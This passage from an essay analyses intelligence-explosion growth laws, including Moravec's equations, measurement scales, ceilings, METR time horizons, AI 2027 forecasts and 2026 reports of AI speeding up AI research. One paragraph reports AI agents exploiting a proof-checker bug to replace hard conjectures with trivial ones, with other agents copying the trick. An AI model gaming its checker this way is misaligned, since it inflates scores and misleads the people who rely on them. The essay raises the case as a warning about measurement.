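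| Years | Doublings with no minimum | Doublings with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 15 | 13 |
| 9 | 21 | 16 |
| 10 | Infinitely many | 21 |
| 11 | No value | 27 |
| 20 | No value | 130 |

After five years, the two versions have completed the same number of doublings. When the first reaches its singularity, the second has grown about two-million-fold, and its growth then levels off at one doubling a month. The second version's growth rate rises along an S-shaped curve, so a hyperbola fitted to the early years would fit well for a long time and then badly overestimate growth.

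The minimum length of a round determines how dramatic the third phase is. At 10% improvement per round, capability grows by 46% a year if a round takes three months, about 140-fold if it takes a week, and about 10^15-fold if it takes a day. Ord warns that speed can be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changes, since research at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

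## What is being measured, and what stops the curve

In the last of Ord's four phases, capability levels off as it approaches an upper limit. Where that limit lies depends partly on the choice of measure. Moravec's W and V describe the same computers, but when people work alone, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, so the shape of the curve depends on which one is plotted. In the combined model, however, both become infinite at the same time.

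### Changes of scale that keep a singularity

Ord calls two measures similar if each grows without limit whenever the other does. V is similar to log V and to every positive power of V. Swapping a measure for a similar one can't create, remove or postpone a singularity, because both pass every finite level before the same date.

The shape of the curve on the way there is less stable. A double exponential in V is a plain exponential in log V and a straight line in log log V, so even "faster than exponential" partly describes the scale. The returns exponent changes as well. If dA/dt = A^p and someone measures B = A^q instead, with q positive, the chain rule gives

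dB/dt = q · B^(1 + (p-1)/q)

If the exponent for A is 2, the exponent for B is 3 when B is the square root of A and 1.5 when B is the square of A. Both exponents are always on the same side of 1, so two groups could report quite different exponents for the same progress and still agree on whether a singularity occurs. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* claims that the exponent stays the same under any increasing rescaling of benchmark losses, but this formula shows that only its position relative to 1 is preserved, and only when the rescaling is a power law.

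Suppose a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year on an opponent that never improves. Since a 400-point gain multiplies playing strength by ten, the same progress looks like this on three scales.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Strength relative to the opponent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

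Progress is linear in the second column, exponential in the third, and almost at a stop in the last. Ord complains that papers describe chess programs as improving "only" linearly when the odds of beating a fixed player have grown exponentially. Elo and strength are similar measures in his sense, but the expected score isn't similar to either because it can't exceed 100%.

### When infinity is an ordinary value

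A change of scale removes a singularity when it maps infinity to a finite number. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. If an AI system fails on 10% of tasks and its failure rate falls linearly to zero over ten months, the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 at the start to 20 after five months and 100 after nine. At ten months that average becomes infinite, while the system's accuracy reaches a finite value, 100%.

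This is the hyperbola again, but its reciprocal is now the failure rate, which really can be zero, so nothing has to break down.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics between singularities that are artefacts of the coordinates and those that no change of coordinates can remove. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained both kinds. The singularity at the center cannot be removed, but physicists established after decades that the one at the event horizon was an artefact.

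For growth curves, though, algebra alone can't separate the two kinds, because taking the reciprocal removes any singularity. Moravec's own model includes a measure without a singularity, the machine share s = exp(t), which rises smoothly to 100% at t = 0. The distinction depends on whether the world can be in the state that the infinite value describes. An error rate of zero is possible, but infinitely many calculations per second are not, as far as anyone knows, so the singularity in V can't be dismissed as an artefact in the same way.

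The capability scale in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* has the opposite problem. It uses the logarithm of L/L*, where L is a system's loss (its error on a benchmark) and L* is the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Capability rises as L falls toward L*. If every loss starts at twice its floor, capability can rise by at most log 2, or 0.69, so it can't diverge. A scale built from the logarithm of L - L* would go to infinity as the loss approached its floor, just as the time between failures does. The paper's theorems about runaway growth require a capability measure with no upper limit, but its proposed benchmark scale has one.

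### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software. The measure resembles the time between failures.

Suppose a model fails at random, on average once in every M hours' worth of human work. It then completes a task of length L with probability exp(-L/M). Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is M · log 2, or about 0.69M. The horizon becomes infinite when the failures stop.

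The definition of an infinite horizon requires less than Ord's reading of it, which is perfect reliability on tasks of this kind at any length. A model that completed 60% of tasks at every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would never fall to one half. This could happen if the model always caught its own mistakes, so that longer tasks were no riskier, but lacked some skill that 40% of the tasks required.

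Even perfect reliability on these tasks would not amount to general capability. Ord says the tasks may not test continual learning, creativity or learning from few examples. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computation. A horizon measures duration, not speed, so he sees little reason why a very long horizon should make each round of AI improvement much shorter.

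He has the same worry about computational efficiency, which most of the economic models take to infinity. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Even with unlimited computing power, current methods might do poorly where no such check exists. An explosion in efficiency could then run to completion and still leave AI worse than people at some kinds of work.

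### A ceiling on Moravec's curve

For computing power itself, something has to stop the curve. The simplest addition to the combined model is a ceiling, K:

dV/dt = V(1 + V)(1 - V/K)

The last factor is close to 1 while V is far below the ceiling K and falls to zero as V reaches K. Suppose K is a million times the parity level and people alone would double computing power every two years. If both equations start at parity, two years before the original singularity, they give the following dates.

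| V | Original equation | With a ceiling of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 days before the singularity | 100 days before |
| 1,000 | 25.3 hours before | 25.1 hours before |
| 100,000 | 15 minutes before | 1 minute after |
| 500,000 | 3 minutes before | 17 minutes after |
| 990,000 | 1.5 minutes before | 25 minutes after |

The original equation is wrong about infinity, but it predicts when computing power will reach 99% of its ceiling to within half an hour. (This assumes that new computers appear instantly, as Moravec's equation does. With a minimum generation time, growth would slow well before the ceiling mattered.)

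Growth also shows little sign of the ceiling in advance, because the percentage growth rate here keeps rising until V is about half of K, one doubling below K itself. On an ordinary S-curve, where exponential growth runs into a limit, that rate falls from the start.

A low ceiling, however, reduces the explosion to a useful speed-up. If K is 10, computing power reaches nine times the parity level about eight months after the original singularity date, which is 2.7 years after parity. People alone would have needed 6.3 years.

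Because V = exp(W), a ceiling on computing power also limits how much remains to be discovered. When K is a million, W can rise by only 13.8 after parity, which is what people working alone would add in 40 years. Anyone who believes Moore's law could have continued at its old pace for another 40 years accepts a ceiling at least that high.

Only a limit on the level itself makes the curve flat, but limits can also apply to speed. Ord notes that a maximum rate of increase, which a fixed number of chip factories might impose, turns the curve into a straight line, while a maximum percentage growth rate turns it into an exponential.

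### Whether a finite world rules the model out

Kurzweil objected to Moravec that a finite world can't yield infinite knowledge. He was surely right, but the objection applies equally to his own preferred curve. His fit to twentieth-century computers, extended to the year 2200, gives about 10^225 calculations per second for $1,000. Even if each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe made 10^100 calculations per second, the total would fall far short of that. A finite world limits every kind of sustained growth, including a plain exponential, so its finiteness doesn't help us choose between curves below that limit.

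Some economists have turned the objection into a rule for accepting models. Sandberg quotes a paper on growth theory that follows the economist Robert Solow in treating infinite knowledge in finite time as impossible. The paper also requires that knowledge shrink toward zero further back in time, but never reach zero at a definite date. When knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X^p, only p = 1, which is exponential growth, meets both conditions. Any p above 1 gives a future singularity, and any p below 1 gives a past date at which knowledge was zero. The rule therefore selects exponential growth without using any data.

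Sandberg replies that nobody should expect such an abstract model to hold for all time. The rule is also weaker than it appears, because it singles out exponential growth only when the alternatives are power laws. With V as the measure of knowledge, Moravec's combined equation already meets the condition on the past, since V shrinks exponentially toward zero going back in time. Adding the ceiling K makes the equation meet the condition on the future too, and growth is still explosive in between.

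The physicist and science fiction writer Gregory Benford was one of thirteen people who commented on Vinge's idea in 1998 for Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He made the blunter objection that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and power failures would interrupt any runaway growth. Michael Nielsen quoted Benford's comment in full in a mailing-list post, *Singularity*.

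Whether resistance prevents the singularity depends on how it grows. Suppose breakdowns destroy computing power at a rate cV, so that dV/dt = V + V² - cV. Starting from parity (V = 1) with c = 1, the singularity comes at t = 1 instead of 0.69. With c = 1.9 it comes at t = 2.56, and growth stops only when c reaches 2. Even then, a starting V above 1 would still lead to a singularity. Resistance reliably prevents the singularity only if it eventually grows about as fast as the feedback. The ceiling K meets this condition because it subtracts V²(1 + V)/K, which grows as V³.

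Vinge agreed with Benford that his own version of the singularity doesn't require anything to become infinite. He was curious what form the resistive term would take and suspected that some seemingly immovable barriers are misconceptions.

Sandberg also quotes the physicist Didier Sornette and a colleague, who regard singularities as idealizations that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much like the critical point at which a material changes phase. This seems the most useful way to read a blow-up date. If the equation holds until then, something outside it must change the regime by that date.

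Growth can leave a hyperbolic curve long before the predicted singularity, as world population did more than fifty years before its predicted doomsday. Sandberg reports Francis Heylighen's interpretation that people began to have fewer children and invest more in each, so the loop between population and technology changed form without reaching a hard limit.

In Rein Taagepera's model of population, technology and resources, also in Sandberg's survey, population grows hyperbolically at first. If resources run out, it levels off and probably declines. If it becomes very large while resources remain, growth becomes double exponential. The model never reaches infinity, but it can switch from one kind of growth to another very quickly. We therefore can't tell from the date of a singularity which regime will follow.

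### Physical limits and nearer ones

The ultimate limits are extremely high. The Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information an object of a given size and energy can hold, allows a one-kilogram object a meter across to store up to about 10^43 bits. Expansion into space doesn't remove the limits, because the volume within reach grows only as the cube of time. Sandberg points out, however, that this slower growth restricts physical resources more clearly than it restricts knowledge.

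If K were 10^30, Moravec's curve would need correcting only in its last billionth of a billionth of a second. Light travels about the width of an atom in that time, so some other limit must come first.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* starts from limits that operators can measure, such as electric power, cooling and memory bandwidth. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data center could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second, and losses in cooling and power conversion lower that limit.

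The paper then bounds the growth of capability, I, by a product:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) · φ(t)

Here φ(t) is the rate of processing that the hardware allows, and Φ(I) is how much capability a given amount of processing adds at level I. By the theorem, limited hardware rules out a singularity if the integral of 1/Φ to infinity diverges, which is the blow-up test applied to Φ. If Φ grows as I², capping the power supply only delays the singularity. This case is equivalent to the software intelligence explosion, in which programs keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. The paper recommends power caps as a safety measure, but by its own theorem a cap is guaranteed to prevent a singularity only if better AI doesn't increase the capability gained from each computation too much.

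That productivity must have a limit too, and Ord expects whatever runs out first to set it. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits on computing, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of that chip. Progress could also stop earlier because of gaps in the training data or flaws in the AI that started the process. Two explosions might therefore end at very different levels, and an explosion need not end in perfect rationality.

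Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve well before any singularity, but they consider the timing unknown. They doubt that fundamental limits help much in predicting it. For example, no computer can search all chess games exhaustively, but programs play superbly without doing so.

Their list of nearer obstacles is more informative. High-quality human text may run out this decade, although AI systems can generate some of their own training data. Experiments on organisms or economies can't be rushed, and neither can building factories. Co-author Alexander Lerchner suspects that systems trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones without testing them against the physical world. If he is right, AI might improve no faster than experimental science.

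Measurement is another obstacle that Genewein and colleagues identify. A system can improve itself only if there is a way to identify which changes are improvements, and nobody knows how to score general ability far above the human level. They describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. If a self-improvement loop optimizes a faulty score, the score could grow toward infinity without any increase in capability.

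### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) makes the most systematic case that the curve would stop early. Thorstad stresses that hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption, and illustrates this with an example from Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Moravec's combined equation gives exactly the same numbers when it starts from parity and people alone would double computing power every 18 months.

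Thorstad is right that the assumption has to hold over a wide range. Some advocates put the target at two or three orders of magnitude above human intelligence, which requires a K of at least several hundred in the model with a ceiling. He is also right that evidence from one point on the curve can't show that the assumption holds that far. Chalmers argued that a small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in the machines they could design. Thorstad answers that this example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

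Thorstad's argument from diminishing returns is less convincing. Besides Moore's law, he cites a fall in new drugs per billion dollars of research from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that ideas get harder to find because of the problem itself, so replacing people with AI wouldn't help. All of this could be true and an explosion could still happen, since the decline behind Moore's law would delay Moravec's singularity by only months. He doesn't show that diminishing returns are steep enough to outweigh the growth in AI labor.

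Thorstad's last argument depends on the choice of scale. He takes the slow gains that Thompson and colleagues found in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding as evidence that intelligence grows less than proportionally with computing power. He concludes that exponential growth in intelligence would need faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

The second step doesn't follow. Chess strength also grows less than proportionally with computing power, but it still grows exponentially, at a lower rate, when computing power does. The conclusion requires a logarithmic measure, which in chess is the Elo scale. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure that improves exponentially, and chess strength on a non-logarithmic scale is one. Forecast errors in degrees are not logarithms of anything so obvious, so his argument is stronger for forecasting.

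He also notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and finds it absurd to conclude that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That conclusion probably is absurd, but "17 times", roughly the natural logarithm of the same number, is no better supported. Moravec's equation doesn't have this problem because V measures computation, and the equation requires only the rate at which that computation produces better computers. Anyone who replaces V with intelligence has to choose a scale first, and then show that the ability to design AI grows with intelligence on that scale.

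## Whether data can tell the growth laws apart

Moravec and Kurzweil disagreed about whether computing would reach a singularity, but in their 2003 exchange they agreed that past data fit both equations that reach one and equations that don't. As Sandberg recounts, Kurzweil thought the data might support a double exponential, but he argued against anything faster because he objected to infinite knowledge, not because of the data.

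One of Moravec's curves, (n/(n - t))^n with n = 20, has a singularity at t = 20 but stays close to exp(t) at first, so it is hard to distinguish from exponential growth using early data.

| t | exp(t) | (20/(20 - t))^20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 8.23 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 148 | 315 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 1,048,576 | 48 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 1.1 trillion | 336,000 |

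Fitting an exponential to real data means choosing its starting value and growth rate, which can make the gap much smaller than the factor of 48 at t = 10. An exponential that starts at 0.55 and grows at a rate of 1.39 stays within a factor of 1.9 of the singular curve from t = 0 to t = 10, while both rise a millionfold. Computers sold in the same year can easily differ in value for money by more than a factor of 1.9.

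Doubling times give a sharper test. They stay constant on an exponential. They fall in a straight line on a curve like (n/(n - t))^n, reaching zero at the singularity, and halve at regular intervals on a double exponential, without ever reaching zero. But if both declines start from the same doubling time and reach half of it on the same date, they never differ by more than about 6% before that date. Shrinking doubling times can therefore rule out a plain exponential long before they can show a singularity.

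### The doomsday date

The best-known test of a fitted singularity ended on 13 November 2026, the doomsday that von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had calculated in 1960 from about two thousand years of population estimates. They predicted that crowding would crush people to death, not that the population would become infinite, as Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011) point out in *The singularity as a phase transition*. World population that day was about 8.3 billion, according to United Nations projections.

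The table compares United Nations estimates with a simplified version of the curve, N = C/(T - t), where T is the doomsday date and C makes the curve match the 1960 population of 3.0 billion.

| Decade ending | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
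| 2000 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 31.5 | 7.9 | 9.4% | 1.2% |

Population growth stopped speeding up around 1970, but the total population was still within 4% of the doomsday curve in 1990. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the curve still held twenty years after the mechanism behind it had changed.

Sandberg describes Sergei Kapitsa's attempt to repair the model. Kapitsa kept the rule that growth depends on the square of population but limited how fast people can reproduce. The limit removes the singularity and puts the turning point of population growth around 2000.

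Kremer's 1993 paper supports the hyperbola better than the fit alone does, because it derives the curve from a mechanism. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income per person stays at subsistence level. Kremer also found evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a curve to world population. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth.

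The mechanism also indicates when the curve should fail. Kremer's hyperbola holds only if people turn extra output into more children rather than higher incomes. Incomes in much of the world were already well above subsistence in 1960. That was a good reason to doubt the doomsday date, and one that curve fitting could not have provided.

### A rival fit with no hyperbola

Hanson fitted the same kind of history with a few exponentials. Using estimates of world output over two million years, he found three eras of roughly steady growth, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. According to Sandberg, a sum of four exponentials fitted better than a hyperbola, and the three eras combined with a constant elasticity of substitution fitted better still.

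In this account, the growth rate is steady for most of history and jumps when a new technology changes the structure of the economy. The past jumps were 246-fold and 144-fold. Another of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. Hanson suggested that if each era lasts about the same number of doublings, the next jump should come during the twenty-first century.

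The contrast with the hyperbola is smaller than it looks. If every era contained ten doublings and each doubling time were 1/150 of the last, all the eras after the industrial one would together take about five months. An endless series of such eras would meet Ord's Zeno condition and so have a singularity too. Hanson doesn't propose an endless series, and three eras are far too few to support one. His fit does show that a series of steps and a smooth hyperbola can both describe two million years of growth while making very different predictions for the next century.

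Computing data raise a similar problem. Nagy and colleagues analyzed six historical series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six departed from a plain exponential by a statistically significant amount, and a hyperbola usually fitted better than Kurzweil's double exponential.

This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weak evidence for Moravec's loop. Electronic computers didn't exist for much of the period, so they can't have caused the early acceleration. Shifts from one technology to another or growth in the number of engineers are more likely causes, and neither has to continue. Nagy and colleagues interpret a hyperbolic trend as a warning that growth must change its form before the singularity.

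### How fast time horizons double

AI data cover only a few years, but some measures have grown enormously in that time. The most widely used is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the tasks in early 2026, and Tadepalli gives the resulting estimates with their 95% intervals. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues give the latest figure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

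| Estimate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Revised tasks, early 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) |
| Revised tasks, early 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | recent models | about 3.6 months (110 days) |

Doubling times have clearly shortened, but it is less clear whether they are still shortening. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the early-2026 revision, already put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November figure. The commentary predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of computing budgets, but the November figure shows neither that slowdown nor a further speed-up.

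One jump to a faster exponential would explain this at least as well as a hyperbola, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 is an obvious candidate for the cause. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability accelerated around that time. Developers train these models on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such problems, so progress on other work may not have accelerated as much.

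The measurements are also getting worse as the models improve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate for one model with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current pace, so noise alone could easily put a few new models above the trend line.

Data from inside the laboratories show slower growth. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the real research tasks AI can do at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's trend predict, and that the gap is widening. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allow a rough check of this claim. From March to October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

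If agents fail at random at a constant rate per hour of work, as in the simple model of time horizons, both pairs of figures imply that the horizon roughly doubled in seven months and was about three to four hours in October. METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on its newest tasks, which have checkable answers. The comparison isn't exact, because researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve. Still, a forecaster who used OpenAI's data would find the original seven-month doubling time and no acceleration.

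### Building the singularity into a forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, used time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. Its timelines forecast, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the usual reason for expecting doubling times to shrink, which is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks already has most of what it needs to work for several months.

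That may be right, but a fixed percentage reduction in doubling time also guarantees a singularity. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, all of them together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at the end of that period, whatever its starting value.

The blogger titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), and showed that even very large changes to the starting horizon barely changed the forecast on this branch of the model. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of 20,000 hours, about ten years of human work, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

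| Reduction per doubling | Starting from one hour | Starting from one second | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 months | 117 months | Never |
| 5% | 47 months | 66 months | 90 months |
| 10% | 35 months | 42 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 27 months | 30 months | 30 months |

With a 10% reduction, starting from one second instead of one hour delays the date by only seven months, although the AI is 3,600 times less capable by this measure. Present ability, which METR measures best, therefore has little effect on the date. The date depends mainly on the percentage reduction, which nobody can estimate well from a handful of noisy doublings.

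The forecast assumed the acceleration instead of deriving it from any effect AI was having on research, and this matters more than the infinite horizon.

In the group's later AI Futures Model, which it kept updating through 2026, the pace of progress depends on how much of AI research is automated. The model emphasizes research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Acceleration can then come from the feedback loop itself, as in Moravec's equation, and forecasters can compare the predicted speed-up with the actual speed-up in laboratories. By November 2026 the model had failed one such comparison because progress was faster than it predicted.

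### Measured speed-ups

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, is the most direct measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. The main result, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause this.

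METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues put this speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

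However, the estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own doubts, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look fast.

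Telling the growth laws apart also depends heavily on models the public can't use. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in capability followed by the old rate of progress. Unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how those models fit the trend. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much.

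By contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company said its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But in a late-November interview, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's contribution is large enough for researchers to notice but too small to change the index's growth rate, or if things changed between the two statements. An interview isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

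### Comparing speed with the machine share

Moravec's combined equation predicts that if machines contribute a share s of research progress, growth should be 1/(1 - s) times as fast as with people alone. These laboratory reports can be used to test that prediction, but they include several figures that might stand for s, and those figures imply very different speedups.

| Possible measure of the machine share | s | Predicted speed |
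|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: code changes that need no human contribution | 12% | 1.14 |
| Anthropic: research work done with only high-level supervision, August | 26% | 1.35 |
| OpenAI: headcount that the median researcher would trade to keep coding agents | 40% | 1.67 |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents complete | 46% | 1.85 |
| Anthropic: staff reports of being 12 times as productive | 92% | 12 |

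AI also writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. Using that share as s would predict at least a doubling of speed, which the company didn't see. The prediction fails because s is the part of the progress that would be missing without AI, and the share of code measures only how much AI types. People steered or contributed to about 88% of the code changes. Using the remaining 12% as s predicts a speed-up of only 14%, small enough to go undetected in a noisy index.

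Anthropic's figure of 26% for the machine share of work implies a smaller speed-up than the 1.7-fold one that Lifland and colleagues calculate, which would need a share of 41%. But the share was rising quickly, and the figure excludes all work in which AI closely assists a person. METR found that Anthropic's research still advanced mainly through such assistance, so the true machine share should be higher than 26%.

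A single percentage can mislead because agents' success rates in OpenAI's data vary widely by task. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If research needs all of these to advance together, the high success rate on monitoring adds little to overall progress. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also notes that more research activity at OpenAI doesn't by itself establish faster scientific progress.

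The headcount question is a cleverer way to estimate s. A team that would give up 40% of its people to keep its agents is implying that the remaining 60%, with agents, do as much as the full team without them. But it is still an opinion survey, and these have a bad record here. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also considers the 12-fold figure, which comes from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence.

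### How twelvefold could become twofold

The staff reports may be more accurate than they seem. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. Training computation keeps growing at its old rate, so software must provide the entire increase. If software and computation previously contributed equally, software progress must triple in speed. If labor and experimental computing power contribute equally to software research, combined as a weighted product, tripling its speed takes nine times the labor.

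Under the same assumptions, a 12-fold gain in labor makes software progress √12, or about 3.5, times as fast and overall progress 2.2 times as fast. This is close to METR's estimate. Machines can therefore do a large share of the *labor* while progress speeds up only modestly, because computing power is a bottleneck that Moravec's equation leaves out.

Diminishing returns reduce the effect further. Cotra explains that faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so a laboratory needs more and more help from AI to hold its new pace. She therefore puts the present gain in labor at perhaps tenfold. The agreement with the staff reports is encouraging but not very strong, since other reasonable weights for labor and computation would give quite different answers.

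What happens next depends on which explanation is right. If laboratories have measured s badly, Moravec's equation may still hold with a corrected share. If computing power limits the speed, the gains from more AI labor are smaller than the equation predicts but can continue. Of the three, only steeply diminishing returns could make the acceleration fade by itself. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

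### Dates from the same data

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. An exponential fitted to staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, and a later date when the histories must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

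Under Moravec's equation, the same two speed-ups, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, imply machine shares of 17% and 41%. Since the share grows exponentially in this model, it would reach 100% about six months after November. In the table, the May figure is fixed and the November figure varies within METR's range of uncertainty.

| Speed-up from AI, November 2026 | Machine share | Singularity in Moravec's equation |
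|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 23% | February 2029 |
| 1.4 | 29% | January 2028 |
| 1.7 | 41% | May 2027 |
| 2.5 | 60% | January 2027 |

These are not forecasts, because two uncertain points determine the curve completely and so can't test it. But the curve can be checked independently, since the share should double once per humans-only doubling time. With Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for software efficiency, a share of 17% in May should have become 33% in November, giving a speed-up of 1.5. The estimated speed-up is somewhat higher, but the difference is well within the error.

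A law without a singularity can also pass through the same two points. Suppose the growth rate rises by the same factor every six months, as on a double exponential. By mid-February 2027, progress would be 2.0 times as fast as with people alone, compared with 2.8 times in Moravec's equation. An estimate as uncertain as METR's could not reliably distinguish the two. By mid-April the figures would be 2.3 and 8, which are easy to distinguish, but Moravec's curve would then be only a month from its singularity. Training runs that take months would probably have held growth below Moravec's curve by then, so a speed-up well short of eightfold wouldn't show which law had been right in November.
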